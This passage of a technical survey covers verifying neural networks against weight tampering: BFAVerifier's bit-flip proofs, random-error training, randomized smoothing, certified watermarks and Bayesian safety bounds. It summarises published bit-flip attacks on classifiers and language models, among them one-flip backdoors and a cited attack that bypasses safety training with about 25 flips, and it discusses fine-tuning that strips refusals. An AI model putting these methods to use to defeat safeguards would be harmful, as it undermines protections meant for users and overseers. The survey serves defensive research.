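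To measure the benefit of intervals, they also ran DeepPoly separately on every possible attack. They did this for a random sample of 100 weights and up to 100 biases from each layer. The table shows how many of these parameters the intervals proved safe, and the total computing time over all settings:

| Bits | Safe: fixed pixels, one flip | Safe: pixels ±4, four flips | Time, every attack separately | Time, intervals |
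|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 98.6% | 95.1% | 72.9 hours | 14.2 hours |
| 8 | 99.0% | 95.2% | 488.2 hours | 14.8 hours |

Using intervals was about 5 times faster at 4 bits and 33 times faster at 8 bits. The speedup is larger at 8 bits because there are 162 ways to flip up to four bits of an 8-bit parameter, but only 15 for a 4-bit parameter, while computing with intervals takes about the same time in both cases.

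Using intervals was faster and lost almost no precision. To the two decimal places reported, every parameter that passed the separate checks also passed with intervals. Skipping the splitting step would have saved less than an hour, and the intervals would have missed up to 0.59% of the sampled parameters.

Intervals also proved up to 0.11% of parameters safe that the separate checks could not. This can happen, even though an interval contains more weights, because DeepPoly chooses its lower lines by area, which does not always give the best final bound. A wider range can change which line it chooses, and occasionally the new line gives a better bound.

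These percentages are averages over a sample that takes the same number of weights from each layer, even though the layers differ greatly in size, so they don't show what percentage is safe across a whole network. In a network with three hidden layers of 100 neurons, more than 70% of the parameters are weights on the input pixels. Many of those pixels are black in any given image, and if a pixel is fixed at zero, flipping bits in its weights has no effect.

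### Proofs for whole networks

A single unsafe parameter is enough for an attack, so a prediction is certified only if all the parameters pass. Zhang and colleagues ran the full method, including the integer program, on the networks with up to 50 neurons per layer. It reached an answer for all 2,160 combinations of network, input region and number of flips. They describe this as verifying the absence of attacks, but many of the answers were successful attacks. They report these results for 8-bit networks with fixed pixels and a single flip:

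| Hidden layers | Images proved safe | Images with a successful attack |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 neurons | 0 | 20 |
| 3 of 30 neurons | 11 | 9 |
| 3 of 50 neurons | 20 | 0 |
| 5 of 10 neurons | 0 | 20 |
| 5 of 30 neurons | 20 | 0 |
| 5 of 50 neurons | 0 | 20 |

Of the 120 predictions, 51 were safe and 69 were not, although at least 99.2% of the parameters of every network passed the interval test. The interval test alone certified 47 of the 51 safe predictions. It's unclear why the other four needed the integer program, since there is nothing to approximate when the pixels are fixed and the weight has a single value. The cause may be ties or rounding, because the interval test widens its bounds to allow for floating-point errors.

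The results were much worse for ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Zhang and colleagues used 8-bit networks with six hidden layers of 50 neurons, retrained so that DeepPoly could prove more of their safety properties. Each property requires certain advice in a whole range of situations, such as a strong right turn when another aircraft is near and approaching from the left. They tested 55 pairs of a network and a property that the network satisfied before any flips:

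| Situation | Questions | Proved | Attack found | No answer within an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another aircraft approaching | 123 | 1 | 120 | 2 |
| Another aircraft far away | 42 | 13 | 13 | 16 |

Each question about an approaching aircraft covers a range of situations. For nearly every one of these questions, changing a single parameter could make the network give the wrong advice in at least one situation. These questions are stricter than those about a single image because an attack succeeds if the network is wrong anywhere in the range.

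The method did better on two larger MNIST architectures, with three and five hidden layers of 100 neurons. They have about 110,000 and 130,000 parameters. The interval stage took between 12 and 36 minutes on average. Zhang and colleagues tested 20 images on each, so every row below covers 40 questions at each bit width:

| Pixel change | Flips | 4 bits: proved | Attack | Timeout | 8 bits: proved | Attack | Timeout |
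|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | up to 4 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 39 | 1 | 0 |
| ±2 | 1 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 39 | 1 | 0 |
| ±2 | up to 4 | 39 | 1 | 0 | 37 | 3 | 0 |
| ±4 | 1 | 32 | 0 | 8 | 25 | 1 | 14 |
| ±4 | up to 4 | 22 | 2 | 16 | 19 | 3 | 18 |

Including the tests with up to two flips, BFAVerifier proved 612 of 720 predictions safe (85%), found attacks on 20 and ran out of time on 88. The paper's summary table lists all 360 questions for the three-layer architecture as solved, but its separate counts add up to 326. For two other versions of this architecture, with smooth activation functions, intervals alone proved 347 and 311 of 360 predictions safe.

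Flipping up to four bits of a 4-bit parameter can produce any value that four bits can store. The 40 proofs in the second row therefore also show that an attacker could overwrite any one parameter of these 4-bit networks with any storable value without changing the predictions on the images they cover.

None of the larger architectures could be fully verified within an hour. Zhang and colleagues report that one verification query on a network with three hidden layers of 512 neurons took about 14 hours. The networks with up to 6 million parameters were tested only by sampling, which doesn't certify any of their predictions.

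### Do size and bit width explain the differences?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that larger networks are more robust to bit flips. Their networks with 100 neurons per layer did much better than most of the small ones, but their tables indicate that the small networks were trained with quantization in mind, while the large ones were rounded after training, so size is not the only difference. Size also doesn't explain why, among the small networks with five hidden layers, the one with 30 neurons per layer was safe on all 20 images while the one with 50 was safe on none.

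The results also suggest that storing weights in fewer bits makes attacks harder. In the tests with 100 neurons per layer, the tool found 7 attacks at 4 bits and 13 at 8 bits. These counts are small, and they aren't independent because an attack that needs one flip is also available to an attacker who can make four. The tool also ran out of time on 39 questions at 4 bits and 49 at 8 bits, so it may have missed some attacks. Flipping the sign bit shifts a weight by about the layer's largest weight at both widths, so smaller shifts don't explain the difference.

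The location of the vulnerable parameters also varied. In the ACAS Xu networks, the earlier layers contained a larger share of parameters that failed the interval test, while in the small MNIST networks most failures were in the middle layers. This is another reason not to expect one ranking of layers to hold for every network.

### Protecting only some of the parameters

The parameters that fail the interval test include every one that could allow a successful attack. An engineer who can protect them in memory therefore doesn't have to protect the rest, and can skip the integer program. The lists are usually short:

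| Networks | Parameters left to protect, per question |
|---|---|
| MNIST, up to 50 neurons per layer (8 bits, fixed pixels, one flip) | 0.1% to 0.8% |
| MNIST, 100 neurons per layer | up to 0.6% |
| ACAS Xu | 0.1% to 2% |

Each list covers one input region, though, and different images may depend on different parameters. Protecting several images requires protecting the union of their lists. If each of 20 images left 0.1% of the parameters unproved, the union could contain from 0.1% to 2% of them. Zhang and colleagues don't report the size of this union. They note that an attacker could use the same tool to find the best bits to flip.

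In a larger network, too, most of the damage seems to come from a few weights. *SANAI (2026)*, which protects weights with error-correcting codes, estimated how much damage an attack could do through each weight of the image classifier ResNet-18, and the top 1% of weights accounted for nearly all of it. It protected the layers that contained those weights, about a quarter of the model, and protecting the next 8% of weights as well did not improve the results in tests. But these estimates are not proofs, so an attack through a weight outside the protected layers could still succeed.

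### Limits of the method

BFAVerifier's guarantees cover changes to one parameter at a time. To cover simultaneous changes to two, it would have to check every pair, and a network with 110,000 parameters has about 6 billion pairs. SymPoly can bound several uncertain parameters together, but Zhang and colleagues leave open how to group the pairs so that one calculation covers many of them.

Li et al. (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip*, installed backdoors in quantized networks by flipping a single bit. Their attacks succeeded 98.9% of the time on average and did not reduce average accuracy on ordinary images. A proof that a network tolerates bit flips for inputs near an ordinary image would not necessarily rule out such a backdoor, because adding the trigger can move the image outside the certified region.

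The same framework applies to convolutional networks, but the bounds would probably be looser because a convolutional layer uses each stored weight at many positions, and SymPoly has to approximate its effect at each one. Zhang and colleagues expect a significant loss of precision and report no experiments on such networks.

They also leave networks with floating-point weights for future work. Flipping one exponent bit can make such a weight extremely large, and they argue that attacks on these networks succeed so often that testing is more useful than verification.

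As of late 2026, there seems to be no exact verifier for larger networks or for attacks on several parameters. Newer work on large models relies on experiments. For instance, *Rotated Robustness (2026)* transforms the weights of 8-bit language models to make bit flips less harmful. It tests the transformed models against random flips and flips chosen using gradients, but a model that passes could still have a harmful bit that neither test found.

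## Guarantees that hold with high probability

BFAVerifier can rule out attacks on one parameter at a time, but memory at a low supply voltage can flip tens of thousands of bits at once. Guarantees for changes on that scale usually involve probability, and the literature contains three quite different claims:

| Guarantee | What is random | Does it cover chosen changes? |
|---|---|---|
| The expected error under random faults is below a limit | The faults and the test images | No |
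| A vote among noisy copies of the network keeps its prediction | Noise that the defender adds | Yes, within an ℓ2 ball |
| Weights drawn from a known distribution are safe with at least a stated probability | The weights | No |

### Training for random bit errors

Stutz and colleagues trained networks to run on low-voltage memory. In their model, each bit flips independently with probability $p$, but each chip's pattern of faulty cells is permanent. A cell that fails at one voltage also fails at every lower one. Because patterns differ between chips, they simulated 50 chips, each with its own random pattern, and averaged the test error.

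Details of the storage scheme that hardly affect ordinary accuracy matter a great deal once bits flip. These are the test errors of 8-bit networks on CIFAR-10, where each row adds one change to the row above:

| Storage scheme | No flips | $p$ = 0.05% | $p$ = 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One weight range for the whole network | 4.6% | 86.0% | 90.7% |
| A separate range for each layer | 4.4% | 5.5% | 24.8% |
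| Range from the smallest to the largest weight | 4.4% | 6.5% | 40.8% |
| Unsigned integers | 4.4% | 7.0% | 17.0% |
| Rounding to nearest instead of cutting off | 4.3% | 5.1% | 11.3% |

When all weights share a single range, flipping the sign bit changes even a tiny weight by about the magnitude of the largest weight in the network. Stutz and colleagues attribute the worse result in the third row to the sign bit, which no longer matches the weight's sign when the range isn't centred on zero.

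Weight clipping keeps every weight between $-w_{\max}$ and $w_{\max}$ during training. At $p$ = 1%, a limit of 0.05 reduced the error from 32.1% to 7.2%, although the error without flips rose from 4.3% to 5.4%. Small weights don't help by themselves, because the damage from a flip shrinks in proportion to the weights. When Stutz and colleagues scaled an unclipped network down to the range of a clipped one, its error stayed at 35.3%, while the clipped network's was 16.1%. They attribute the benefit to redundancy. Training favours large differences between logits, and a network with small weights can produce them only by using many weights together. Training with targets that required less confidence removed much of the benefit, raising the error of one clipped network from 13.1% to 29.4%.

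Third, they flip random bits during training. Each step computes one gradient with the intact quantized weights and another with a fresh pattern of flips, then uses both to update the floating-point weights. At $p$ = 1.5%, this lowered the error of a clipped network from 12.2% to 8.7%. Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues (2021), in *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness*, reduced the error further to 7.0% by giving each layer its own clipping limit.

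Training on fresh patterns of bit flips is essential. A network trained on one fixed pattern at $p$ = 2.5% had an error of 7.9% on that pattern, but 14.1% on the subset of those flips that remained at $p$ = 1%. A version with clipped weights had an error of 61.6% on random patterns at 2.5%. Training on random patterns carried over much better to real chips. Stutz and colleagues measured an error of 7.3% at a bit error rate of about 1.1% on a chip whose faulty cells line up along columns.

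The same memory also holds inputs and intermediate results. Flipping 0.5% of the input bits raised the error of a network trained only for weight errors to 22.4%. Training on errors in weights, inputs and intermediate results together lowered this to 13.8%, but raised the error to 9.2% when no bits were flipped.

### A bound on the expected error

All these errors are averages over a limited number of patterns and test images. The appendix by Stutz and colleagues bounds how far such an average can lie below the true expected error. Let $n$ be the number of images, $l$ the number of error patterns, and $\hat E$ the measured average. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, the expected error $E$ satisfies

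$$E \ <\ \hat E + \sqrt{\frac{\ln\big((n+1)/\delta\big)}{n}}\,\Big(1 + \sqrt{n/l}\Big)$$

The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality twice. This inequality limits how far the average of independent values between 0 and 1 is likely to be from its expected value. The first use shows that, for each test image, the share of patterns that cause a mistake is close to the true probability of a mistake. Adding up the chance that this fails over all $n$ images puts $n$ inside the logarithm. The second use shows that the test images represent images in general.

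For 10,000 images, a million patterns and δ = 1%, the square root is 0.037 and the factor in brackets is 1.1, so the bound adds 4.1 percentage points. (The appendix prints δ = 0.99 here, but only 0.01 gives the stated result.) In this test at $p$ = 1%, Stutz and colleagues measured an error of 6.73% for a clipped network trained with random flips, so its expected error is below about 10.8% with 99% confidence.

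Their usual 50 patterns are far too few to give a useful bound. With 50 patterns, the factor in brackets rises to about 15, and the bound adds 56 percentage points. The measured error hardly depends on the number of patterns, and was 6.71% for the same network with 50.

A simpler calculation gives a better bound with much less work. Draw a new error pattern for each of the 10,000 images and run each altered network once, on its own image. The outcomes are then independent, and a single application of Hoeffding's inequality adds only

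$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}} \approx 1.5 \text{ percentage points}$$

This takes 10,000 network runs instead of 10 billion, but the longer calculation also estimates the probability of a mistake on each test image. The proof behind the longer calculation omits a factor of 2 in the exponent of Hoeffding's inequality, and restoring it reduces the 4.1 points to 2.9.

Both calculations require only that the patterns be drawn independently from the distribution of interest. The bits within a pattern need not flip independently, so the bound could also cover chips with faults along columns, given enough sample chips.

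An expected error is an average over chips as well as images, but a customer has one chip with one permanent pattern. If the average is at most 10.8%, up to 22% of chips could still have an error of 50% or more. Such chips are probably very rare, because the measured errors had a standard deviation of only 0.15 percentage points across the million patterns.

### Chosen bit errors

The bound also gives no guarantee against an attacker who chooses which bits to flip. Stutz and colleagues studied an attack that may flip a fixed number of bits, at most one per weight. It changes the weights along the gradient, keeps only the largest changes, and reduces each of these to a flip of the highest bit that changed. Training networks against this attack lowered the test error under up to 320 adversarial bit errors from over 90%, which is no better than guessing among ten classes, to 26.22%.

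The figure of 26.22% is the worst result measured in 80 runs of the attack, not a guarantee. Random errors do much less damage. At $p$ = 1%, about 440,000 bits flip in their CIFAR-10 network, but with the best training its error rises only to 6.4%.

### Smoothing over the weights

Randomized smoothing covers every weight change within an ℓ2 ball by replacing the network with a majority vote. The system makes many copies of the stored weights, adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each weight, and outputs the class that most copies predict. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, among others, developed this technique in 2019 for altered inputs, adding the noise to the image, but the same argument works for weights.

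Suppose a noisy copy predicts class $c$ with probability at least $p$, where $p$ is above one half, and an attacker then moves the stored weights by a vector of length $r$. The number of votes that $c$ can lose follows in three steps:

1. Gaussian noise is the same in every direction, so only a copy's position $t$ along the direction of the move matters. Measured from the original weights, $t$ has mean 0 before the move and mean $r$ after it. Its standard deviation is σ in both cases.
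2. The move makes copies with large $t$ more common and copies with small $t$ rarer. Class $c$ therefore loses most if the copies that predict it are those with the smallest $t$. A share $p$ of all copies has $t \le \sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.
3. After the move, the share of copies below the same limit is $\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - r/\sigma\big)$.

This share stays above one half as long as

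$$r < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

With σ = 0.01 and $p$ = 0.99, the radius is about 0.023. A single weight can change by that much if the others stay fixed, but if a million weights change equally, each can change by only about 2.3 × 10⁻⁵. In a layer whose largest weight is 0.1, the guarantee covers neither rounding to 8 bits, which can move each weight by 17 times that amount, nor a single sign flip, which moves a weight by 0.1.

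Adding noise with σ = 0.5 to the example network's first-layer weights, with the second layer fixed, drops neuron 1's output to zero in 0.23% of copies and switches neuron 3 on in about one copy in 90,000. Class A therefore gets about 99.76% of the votes, which gives a certified radius of about 1.41, compared with 0.192 from the spectral-norm bound. This is practically the same as the true Euclidean tolerance of √2, because the derivation assumes the worst case, a flat boundary between safe and unsafe weights, and the boundary in this network is nearly flat.

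For a real network, nobody knows the vote share exactly, so $p$ has to be a lower confidence bound from a sample of copies. Even if all the sampled copies agree, the sample size limits the radius. These are the radii for σ = 0.01 and 99.9% confidence:

| Noisy copies, all in agreement | Lower bound on the vote share | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93.3% | 0.015 |
| 1,000 | 99.31% | 0.025 |
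| 10,000 | 99.93% | 0.032 |
| 100,000 | 99.993% | 0.038 |

Using a thousand times as many copies increases the certified radius only about 2.5-fold. A larger σ increases it with less computation, but only while most of the noisy copies still give the same prediction.

### The guarantee belongs to the vote

The radius applies to the vote over noisy copies, not to the stored network when it runs once without noise. For example, a network with a weight of 1 might fail only when this weight lies between 1.001 and 1.002. Increasing the weight by 0.0015 then makes the stored network fail. With σ = 0.01, however, only about 4% of noisy copies fall in that range, so the vote has a certified radius of about 0.018.

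The guarantee covers only predictions made by the vote, and each one can require running the network hundreds of times or more. One noisy copy can process a whole batch of images, but each image still needs to go through many copies. Near the edge of the radius, the share of votes for $c$ may be barely above one half, so a vote among only a few copies could pick the wrong class. At half the radius in the example with $p$ = 0.99, the share is at least 88%, and 100 copies are enough for a reliable majority.

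The noise has to be added at prediction time to the weights then in memory. If the operator stored noisy copies made in advance, faults would alter each copy separately, and the derivation would no longer apply because it assumes that all copies share the same shift. An attacker who could tamper with the noise generator or the vote count could also make the guarantee fail.

### Watermarks that survive small changes

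The number of runs matters much less for a check that an owner performs rarely, such as looking for a watermark in a suspected copy of a network. In *Certified Neural Network Watermarks with Randomized Smoothing*, Bansal, Chiang and colleagues certify a network's accuracy on trigger images, for which the owner trained it to give prearranged answers. Since accuracy is a number rather than a class, they use the median accuracy over noisy copies of the network instead of a majority vote.

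If a share $\Phi(\epsilon/\sigma)$ of the noisy copies reaches a certain accuracy before the weights move, at least half still reach it after the weights move by less than ε, so the median accuracy can't fall below it. With σ = 1 and ε = 1, the guaranteed median is roughly the 16th percentile of the original accuracies, which Bansal and colleagues estimate from 10,000 copies.

To make the watermark withstand so much noise, they trained on the trigger images with noise of gradually increasing strength, which doubled the computation. These are the certified trigger accuracies for one kind of watermark, text superimposed on the images:

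| Images | Radius 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100% | 95% | 47% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 93% | 51% | 5% |

The watermark lowered ordinary test accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 89.3% to 86.0%. More noise gave larger certificates but lowered test accuracy further. At σ = 1.2, certified trigger accuracy at radius 1 rose to 98% and test accuracy fell to 84.2%.

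Ordinary fine-tuning would take a stolen network out of the certified region well before the end of the first pass through the data. In that pass, it moved the weights by 2.7 to 2.9 at a low learning rate and by more than 19 at a higher one. Bansal and colleagues argue that certifying a radius above 1.8 would be meaningless, because an attack that moves the weights that far can reduce test accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 8.4%. But a thief wants to remove the watermark and keep the accuracy, and a larger ball still contains many accurate networks that fine-tuning easily reaches.

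The watermarks often lasted much longer than the certificate promised. After 50 passes of fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, the median trigger accuracy was still 100%. But training the stolen network to imitate its own outputs, with an added penalty on the weights, reduced the median to 0%. In a separate test, two variants of fine-tuning also reduced it to 0% in about half a minute, although the network still gave many of the prearranged answers when run without noise. The owner needs access to the weights to add noise for the certified check, so the check doesn't work on a network that a thief offers only as an online service.

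### Safe boxes of weights

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over weights, called the posterior, instead of a single set of weights. *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker et al., 2020) bounds the probability that a network drawn from the posterior is safe, meaning that its output stays in a permitted set for every input in a given region.

This probability equals the posterior probability of the set of all safe weights. The full set is too complicated to describe, but any part of it provides a lower bound. *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) gives the algorithm:

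1. Draw weights from the posterior and build a box around them, with wider sides for weights that vary more.
2. Bound the outputs for all the weights in the box and all the inputs in the region, for instance with interval propagation.
3. Keep the box if every possible output is permitted, and repeat with new draws.
4. Add up the probabilities of the boxes. If some overlap, use the Bonferroni bound, which subtracts the probability of each pairwise overlap.

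If the weights vary independently, the probability that they fall in a given box is the product of the probabilities that each weight falls within its interval. Random draws determine where the boxes go, but the proof for each box covers every setting of the weights inside it. The resulting lower bound on the probability is therefore certain, whereas the confidence bounds above have a small chance of being wrong.

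In the example network, let each first-layer weight vary around its original value with a standard deviation of 0.5, as in the smoothing example. The input is fixed, and safe weights are those for which the network predicts A:

| Safe weights counted | Probability |
|---|---|
| One box, every weight within 1 of its original value | 75.6% |
| One box, neuron 1's weights positive, neuron 3's negative, neuron 2's unrestricted | 95.2% |
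| All safe weights | 99.8% |

A single box with a better shape raises the bound from 75.6% to 95.2% because it leaves out limits that are unnecessary for the prediction.

In larger networks, small boxes contain almost no probability. If a network has 1,000 independent weights, a box that extends two standard deviations either side of each mean has a probability of about 6 × 10⁻²¹. To contain 90% of the probability, the box would have to extend 3.9 standard deviations, or 5.3 if the network had a million weights. A useful bound therefore requires either a proof over a very wide box or proofs over a very large number of small ones.

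Bayesian neural networks usually average the predictions of many draws before making a decision, and the average can be right even when some draws are wrong. *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks* therefore also bounds the outcome of this decision, and calls this kind of robustness decision robustness. The algorithm can compute these bounds using boxes that aren't entirely safe.

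Adding up the probability of weights known to be safe works for random bit flips too. Suppose an exact verifier has proved that a prediction survives any single bit flip in a network with 110,000 parameters of 8 bits each. If each bit flips independently with a probability of one in ten million, there is a 99.6% chance that at most one bit flips, so the prediction is safe with at least that probability. At one in a million, the guarantee falls to 78%. At the 1% error rate of low-voltage memory, about 8,800 bits flip on average, so the single-flip proof guarantees practically nothing.

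## Which real faults and tampering the certificates cover

A certificate helps only if it covers the weight changes that occur in practice. The table lists common changes and the guarantees available for them. Unless stated otherwise, weights are 8-bit integers and sizes are in rounding steps.

| Change | Largest change to one weight | Weights changed | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding to nearest | half a step | nearly all | ε-box over all layers, if the certified radius is large enough |
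| Random low-voltage errors in 1% of bits | usually at most 128 steps | about 8% | limit on the expected error, with high probability |
| One flipped bit in an integer weight | 128 steps | 1 | exact verification, for small networks |
| One flipped exponent bit in a 32-bit floating-point weight | a factor of 2¹²⁸ | 1 | none in practice |
| One flipped bit in a 32-bit integer bias | 2³¹ steps | 1 bias | exact verification in principle, but untested |
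| Several chosen flips | usually at most 128 steps | a few to several hundred | no certificate for the prediction |
| Fine-tuning | no fixed limit | often a large share | smoothing or interval bounds, while the weights stay in the certified region |
| Replacement of the whole file | no limit | all | none |

In the first three rows, the storage format or a model of the hardware limits in advance how much the weights can change. Fine-tuning and file replacement have no such limit, so a certificate can cover them only if something else keeps the weights close to the originals.

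### Floating-point numbers and wide integers

A 32-bit floating-point number has a sign bit, eight exponent bits and 23 bits for its digits. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a weight of 0.078125, or 1.25 × 2⁻⁴, which a single bit flip can turn into 1.25 × 2¹²⁴, or about 2.7 × 10³⁷. The computer adds 127 to the exponent before storing it, so it stores −4 as 123, which is 01111011 in binary. Flipping the top bit gives 251, which stands for an exponent of 124. Every weight smaller than 2 in magnitude has a 0 in that position, so flipping that bit would have the same effect on nearly every weight in a typical network.

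Such a flip doesn't change every prediction. If the weight raises the logit of the class the network already predicts, its margin over the other classes grows. But the network will then tend to predict that class for every input that activates the neuron, so its overall accuracy can still collapse.

BFAVerifier could cover bit flips in floating-point networks by using wider intervals, but Zhang and colleagues have not tested this. They cite attacks on such networks with success rates of nearly 99%.

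Quantization removes the exponent from most weights, but Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* that common software keeps a few parameters at high precision. PyTorch stores the biases of its quantized layers as floating-point numbers. The official compressed files of the language models Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2 also store normalization weights this way. These weights scale a layer's values after the network has brought them to a standard size.

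Other software stores biases as 32-bit integers, whose step is the weight step times the step of the layer's input. If the weight step is 0.01 and the input step is 0.05, the bias step is 0.0005, and flipping the bit worth 2³⁰ changes the bias by about 537,000. If the layer's 8-bit outputs also have a step of 0.05, their range is 12.75. A flip in one of the highest bits therefore leaves every neuron that uses the bias stuck at the lowest or highest value in its range, whatever the input.

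Abumandour and colleagues found that, across six quantized classifiers, the expected squared change in the logits was 65 to 12,000 times larger for a bit flip in a typical group of 32-bit biases than for one in a typical group of 8-bit weights.

Zhang and colleagues' proofs cover biases, but assume that each bias has the same number of bits as a weight. The proofs therefore do not apply to software that stores biases in 32 bits. Zhang and colleagues say that BFAVerifier can handle mixed precision by using different intervals, but they report no tests of this. Flipping a bit in a 32-bit bias can change it so much that the tool might mostly find attacks.

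### How few flips were enough

Abumandour and colleagues attacked the six classifiers and four language models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. They counted an attack as successful if the model afterward did no better than always giving the most common answer. In simulations where every flip landed in the high-precision parameters, at least 81.5% of attacks on each model succeeded. The median successful attack needed at most 24 flips.

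Flips chosen uniformly at random from all the stored bits did far less damage. After 64 flips, median accuracy had hardly changed for five of the six classifiers, and a language model fell to chance in at most 12.5% of runs. The high-precision parameters hold less than 0.04% of the language models' bits, so random flips rarely hit them.

The attack also worked on a desktop computer with up-to-date software and a built-in defence against Rowhammer in its memory. These are results for some of the models:

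| Model | Accuracy before | Median accuracy after | Average flips in the targeted parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet8 | 78.0% | 10.5% | 2.7 |
| ResNet50 | 96.1% | 21.6% | 9.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 56.5% | 25.0% | 64 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 62.2% | 25.0% | 66 |
| Phi-4-Mini | 63.3% | 25.0% | 67 |

The language models answered multiple-choice questions, on which random guessing is right 25% of the time. The attacker had to run a program on the same machine and know the model's architecture, but did not need its weights, training data or any test data. Most earlier attacks on quantized networks required all the weights and some test data.

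Few memory modules have so few flippable bits that they would be safe from such an attack. In simulated memory where only one bit in 100 million (0.01 per million) could flip, up to 84% of attacks on the classifiers succeeded, while attacks using three earlier methods never succeeded. Abumandour and colleagues cite measurements on 40 DDR4 modules in which between 0.11 and 2,065 of every million tested bits flipped.

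An attacker who knows the weights can choose more damaging flips. *SANAI* reproduces two such published attacks in software. The first used ten flips to reduce Llama-3-8B-Instruct's accuracy from 71.0% to 27.0% on the same kind of questions. The second is designed to keep the text fluent so that nobody notices the damage. With 160 flips, it lowered the model's accuracy from 70.0% to 37.0% but raised its perplexity only from 10.9 to 12.3. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text. The second attack had little effect on Qwen2.5-7B, whose accuracy fell from 78.5% to 76.0%.

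Bit flips can do harm besides reducing accuracy. Abumandour and colleagues also cite an attack that bypasses language models' safety training with at most 25 chosen flips. A proof about single flips on ordinary inputs covers neither this attack nor the one-flip backdoors of Li et al.

### From small classifiers to language models

The largest networks on which BFAVerifier completed whole proofs have about 130,000 parameters. ResNet50 has 23.5 million, about 180 times as many. Llama-2-13B, the largest language model in *SANAI*'s tests, has 100,000 times as many parameters as the certified networks and is small by current standards.

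Architecture is an obstacle as well as size. Two of the classifiers that Abumandour and colleagues attacked are small: ResNet8 has 77,700 parameters, and the speech classifier DS-CNN has 22,600. But both are convolutional, and Zhang and colleagues have not tested BFAVerifier on convolutional networks.

Testing every possible single-bit flip in a language model would also take too long. A model with 3.2 billion 8-bit weights has 25.6 billion such flips. At a thousand model runs per second, testing them all on one prompt would take almost ten months.

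That test would cover only the next token (a word or piece of a word). Certifying a whole answer takes one proof per token, each for the prompt plus the part of the answer already written. If every proof covers the same set of weight changes, and the model always picks the most likely token, the full answer can't change. A 200-token answer needs 200 proofs, and a small margin on any one token can make its proof fail.

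Xu and colleagues' software could be a starting point for language models, which are transformers, because it can bound a transformer's operations and treat weights as uncertain. But their experiments with uncertain weights used only small three-layer networks. Bounds that are already loose for networks of this size would probably be useless after dozens of transformer layers.

### Fine-tuning and open weights

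Fine-tuning changes weights in order to change behaviour, so a useful certificate would protect particular behaviours rather than every prediction. It might cover a watermark, accuracy on an earlier task or the refusal of dangerous requests.

Fine-tuning often changes too many weights for the certificates to cover. In one test by Abumandour and colleagues, 50 passes of fine-tuning changed up to 40.1% of a classifier's 8-bit weights. Changing a weight by even one quantization step shifts it by twice the largest rounding error.

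A cooperative developer can solve this problem by limiting the training, as the method for continual learning with weight intervals does. But when a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone who downloads them can train without that limit.

A certified radius for a model with a protected behaviour would establish only that removing the behaviour takes a weight change of at least a certain size. Suppose the radius is 1, the gradient's length never exceeds 1, and the attacker uses plain gradient descent. With a learning rate of 0.001, leaving the certified region takes at least 1,000 steps. With a learning rate of 0.01, it could take only 100, so the radius alone does not set a minimum number of steps for the attacker.

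No guarantee can cover unlimited changes to the weights, because an attacker could then replace the model with another of the same architecture that lacks the protected behaviour. A proof therefore has to limit how far the attacker can move the weights, or how much computation or data the attacker can use. The certified watermark has a proven guarantee for weight changes within a certain radius, but that radius is too small to cover ordinary fine-tuning.

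Empirical tamper resistance is a weaker claim than a certificate. Developers try to remove a behaviour by fine-tuning and report how often it survives. Such tests can show that the behaviour is hard to remove with the methods tried, but another method may still succeed, as one did against the watermarks.

### Faults that weight certificates leave out

Even if every weight stays within the certified set, the network can still fail. It may receive an input that no one has checked, or a stored number that the proof treats as fixed may change.

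In Zhang and colleagues' scheme, for example, the proof covers changes to the stored integers but not to the step that multiplies them. In the example network, one flip that reverses the sign of the first layer's step also reverses the sign of all six of that layer's weights, although the stored integers stay the same. On the input (1, 1), the hidden values become 0, 0 and 3, the logits become −15 for A and 0 for B, and the network predicts B.

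Faults can also disturb the computation itself. Zhang and colleagues mention attacks that briefly disrupt a chip's clock signal, making the chip compute activation functions incorrectly. The weights in memory remain correct, so a weight certificate would not cover the fault and a check of the stored file would not detect it.

Attackers can also target the program that runs the network. Yan, Qiu and Zhang (2025), in *ObfusBFA*, examined OpenBLAS, a shared library for matrix calculations. It contains 154,554 conditional jumps, which are points where the program chooses between two paths. They reversed each jump in turn and ran an image classifier each time. Only 85 of the changes reduced accuracy, and another 148 caused crashes or timeouts. But one harmful change in a shared library can affect every network that uses it. Yan and colleagues knew of no earlier defence for these libraries.

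### Detecting and repairing changes

Error-correcting memory and integrity checks add information that lets a system detect or repair changes to the weights. They do not analyse how a change affects a prediction, so unlike certificates, they can protect a network of any size.

The usual safeguard against a replaced file is a cryptographic hash, a short value that almost certainly changes if any part of the file does. The system compares the file's hash with a trusted value before loading the model. This catches even a replacement that behaves normally on every test input. But it doesn't detect bits that flip after loading, so the system has to repeat the check on the weights in memory.

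Ordinary error-correcting memory can repair only one flipped bit per word, and Yan and colleagues note that advanced forms of Rowhammer can bypass it. They also list methods designed for neural networks. These methods store checksums for groups of weights, hash selected layers or run a second network to check the first. Two of them add 9% to 10% to the computation or running time.

Detection alone doesn't restore a correct answer. Abumandour and colleagues tested DeepDyve, a defence that repeats a calculation when a smaller checking network disagrees with the main one. After an attack on both networks, DeepDyve flagged more than 96% of inputs, but repeating the calculation didn't help because the weights were still corrupted.

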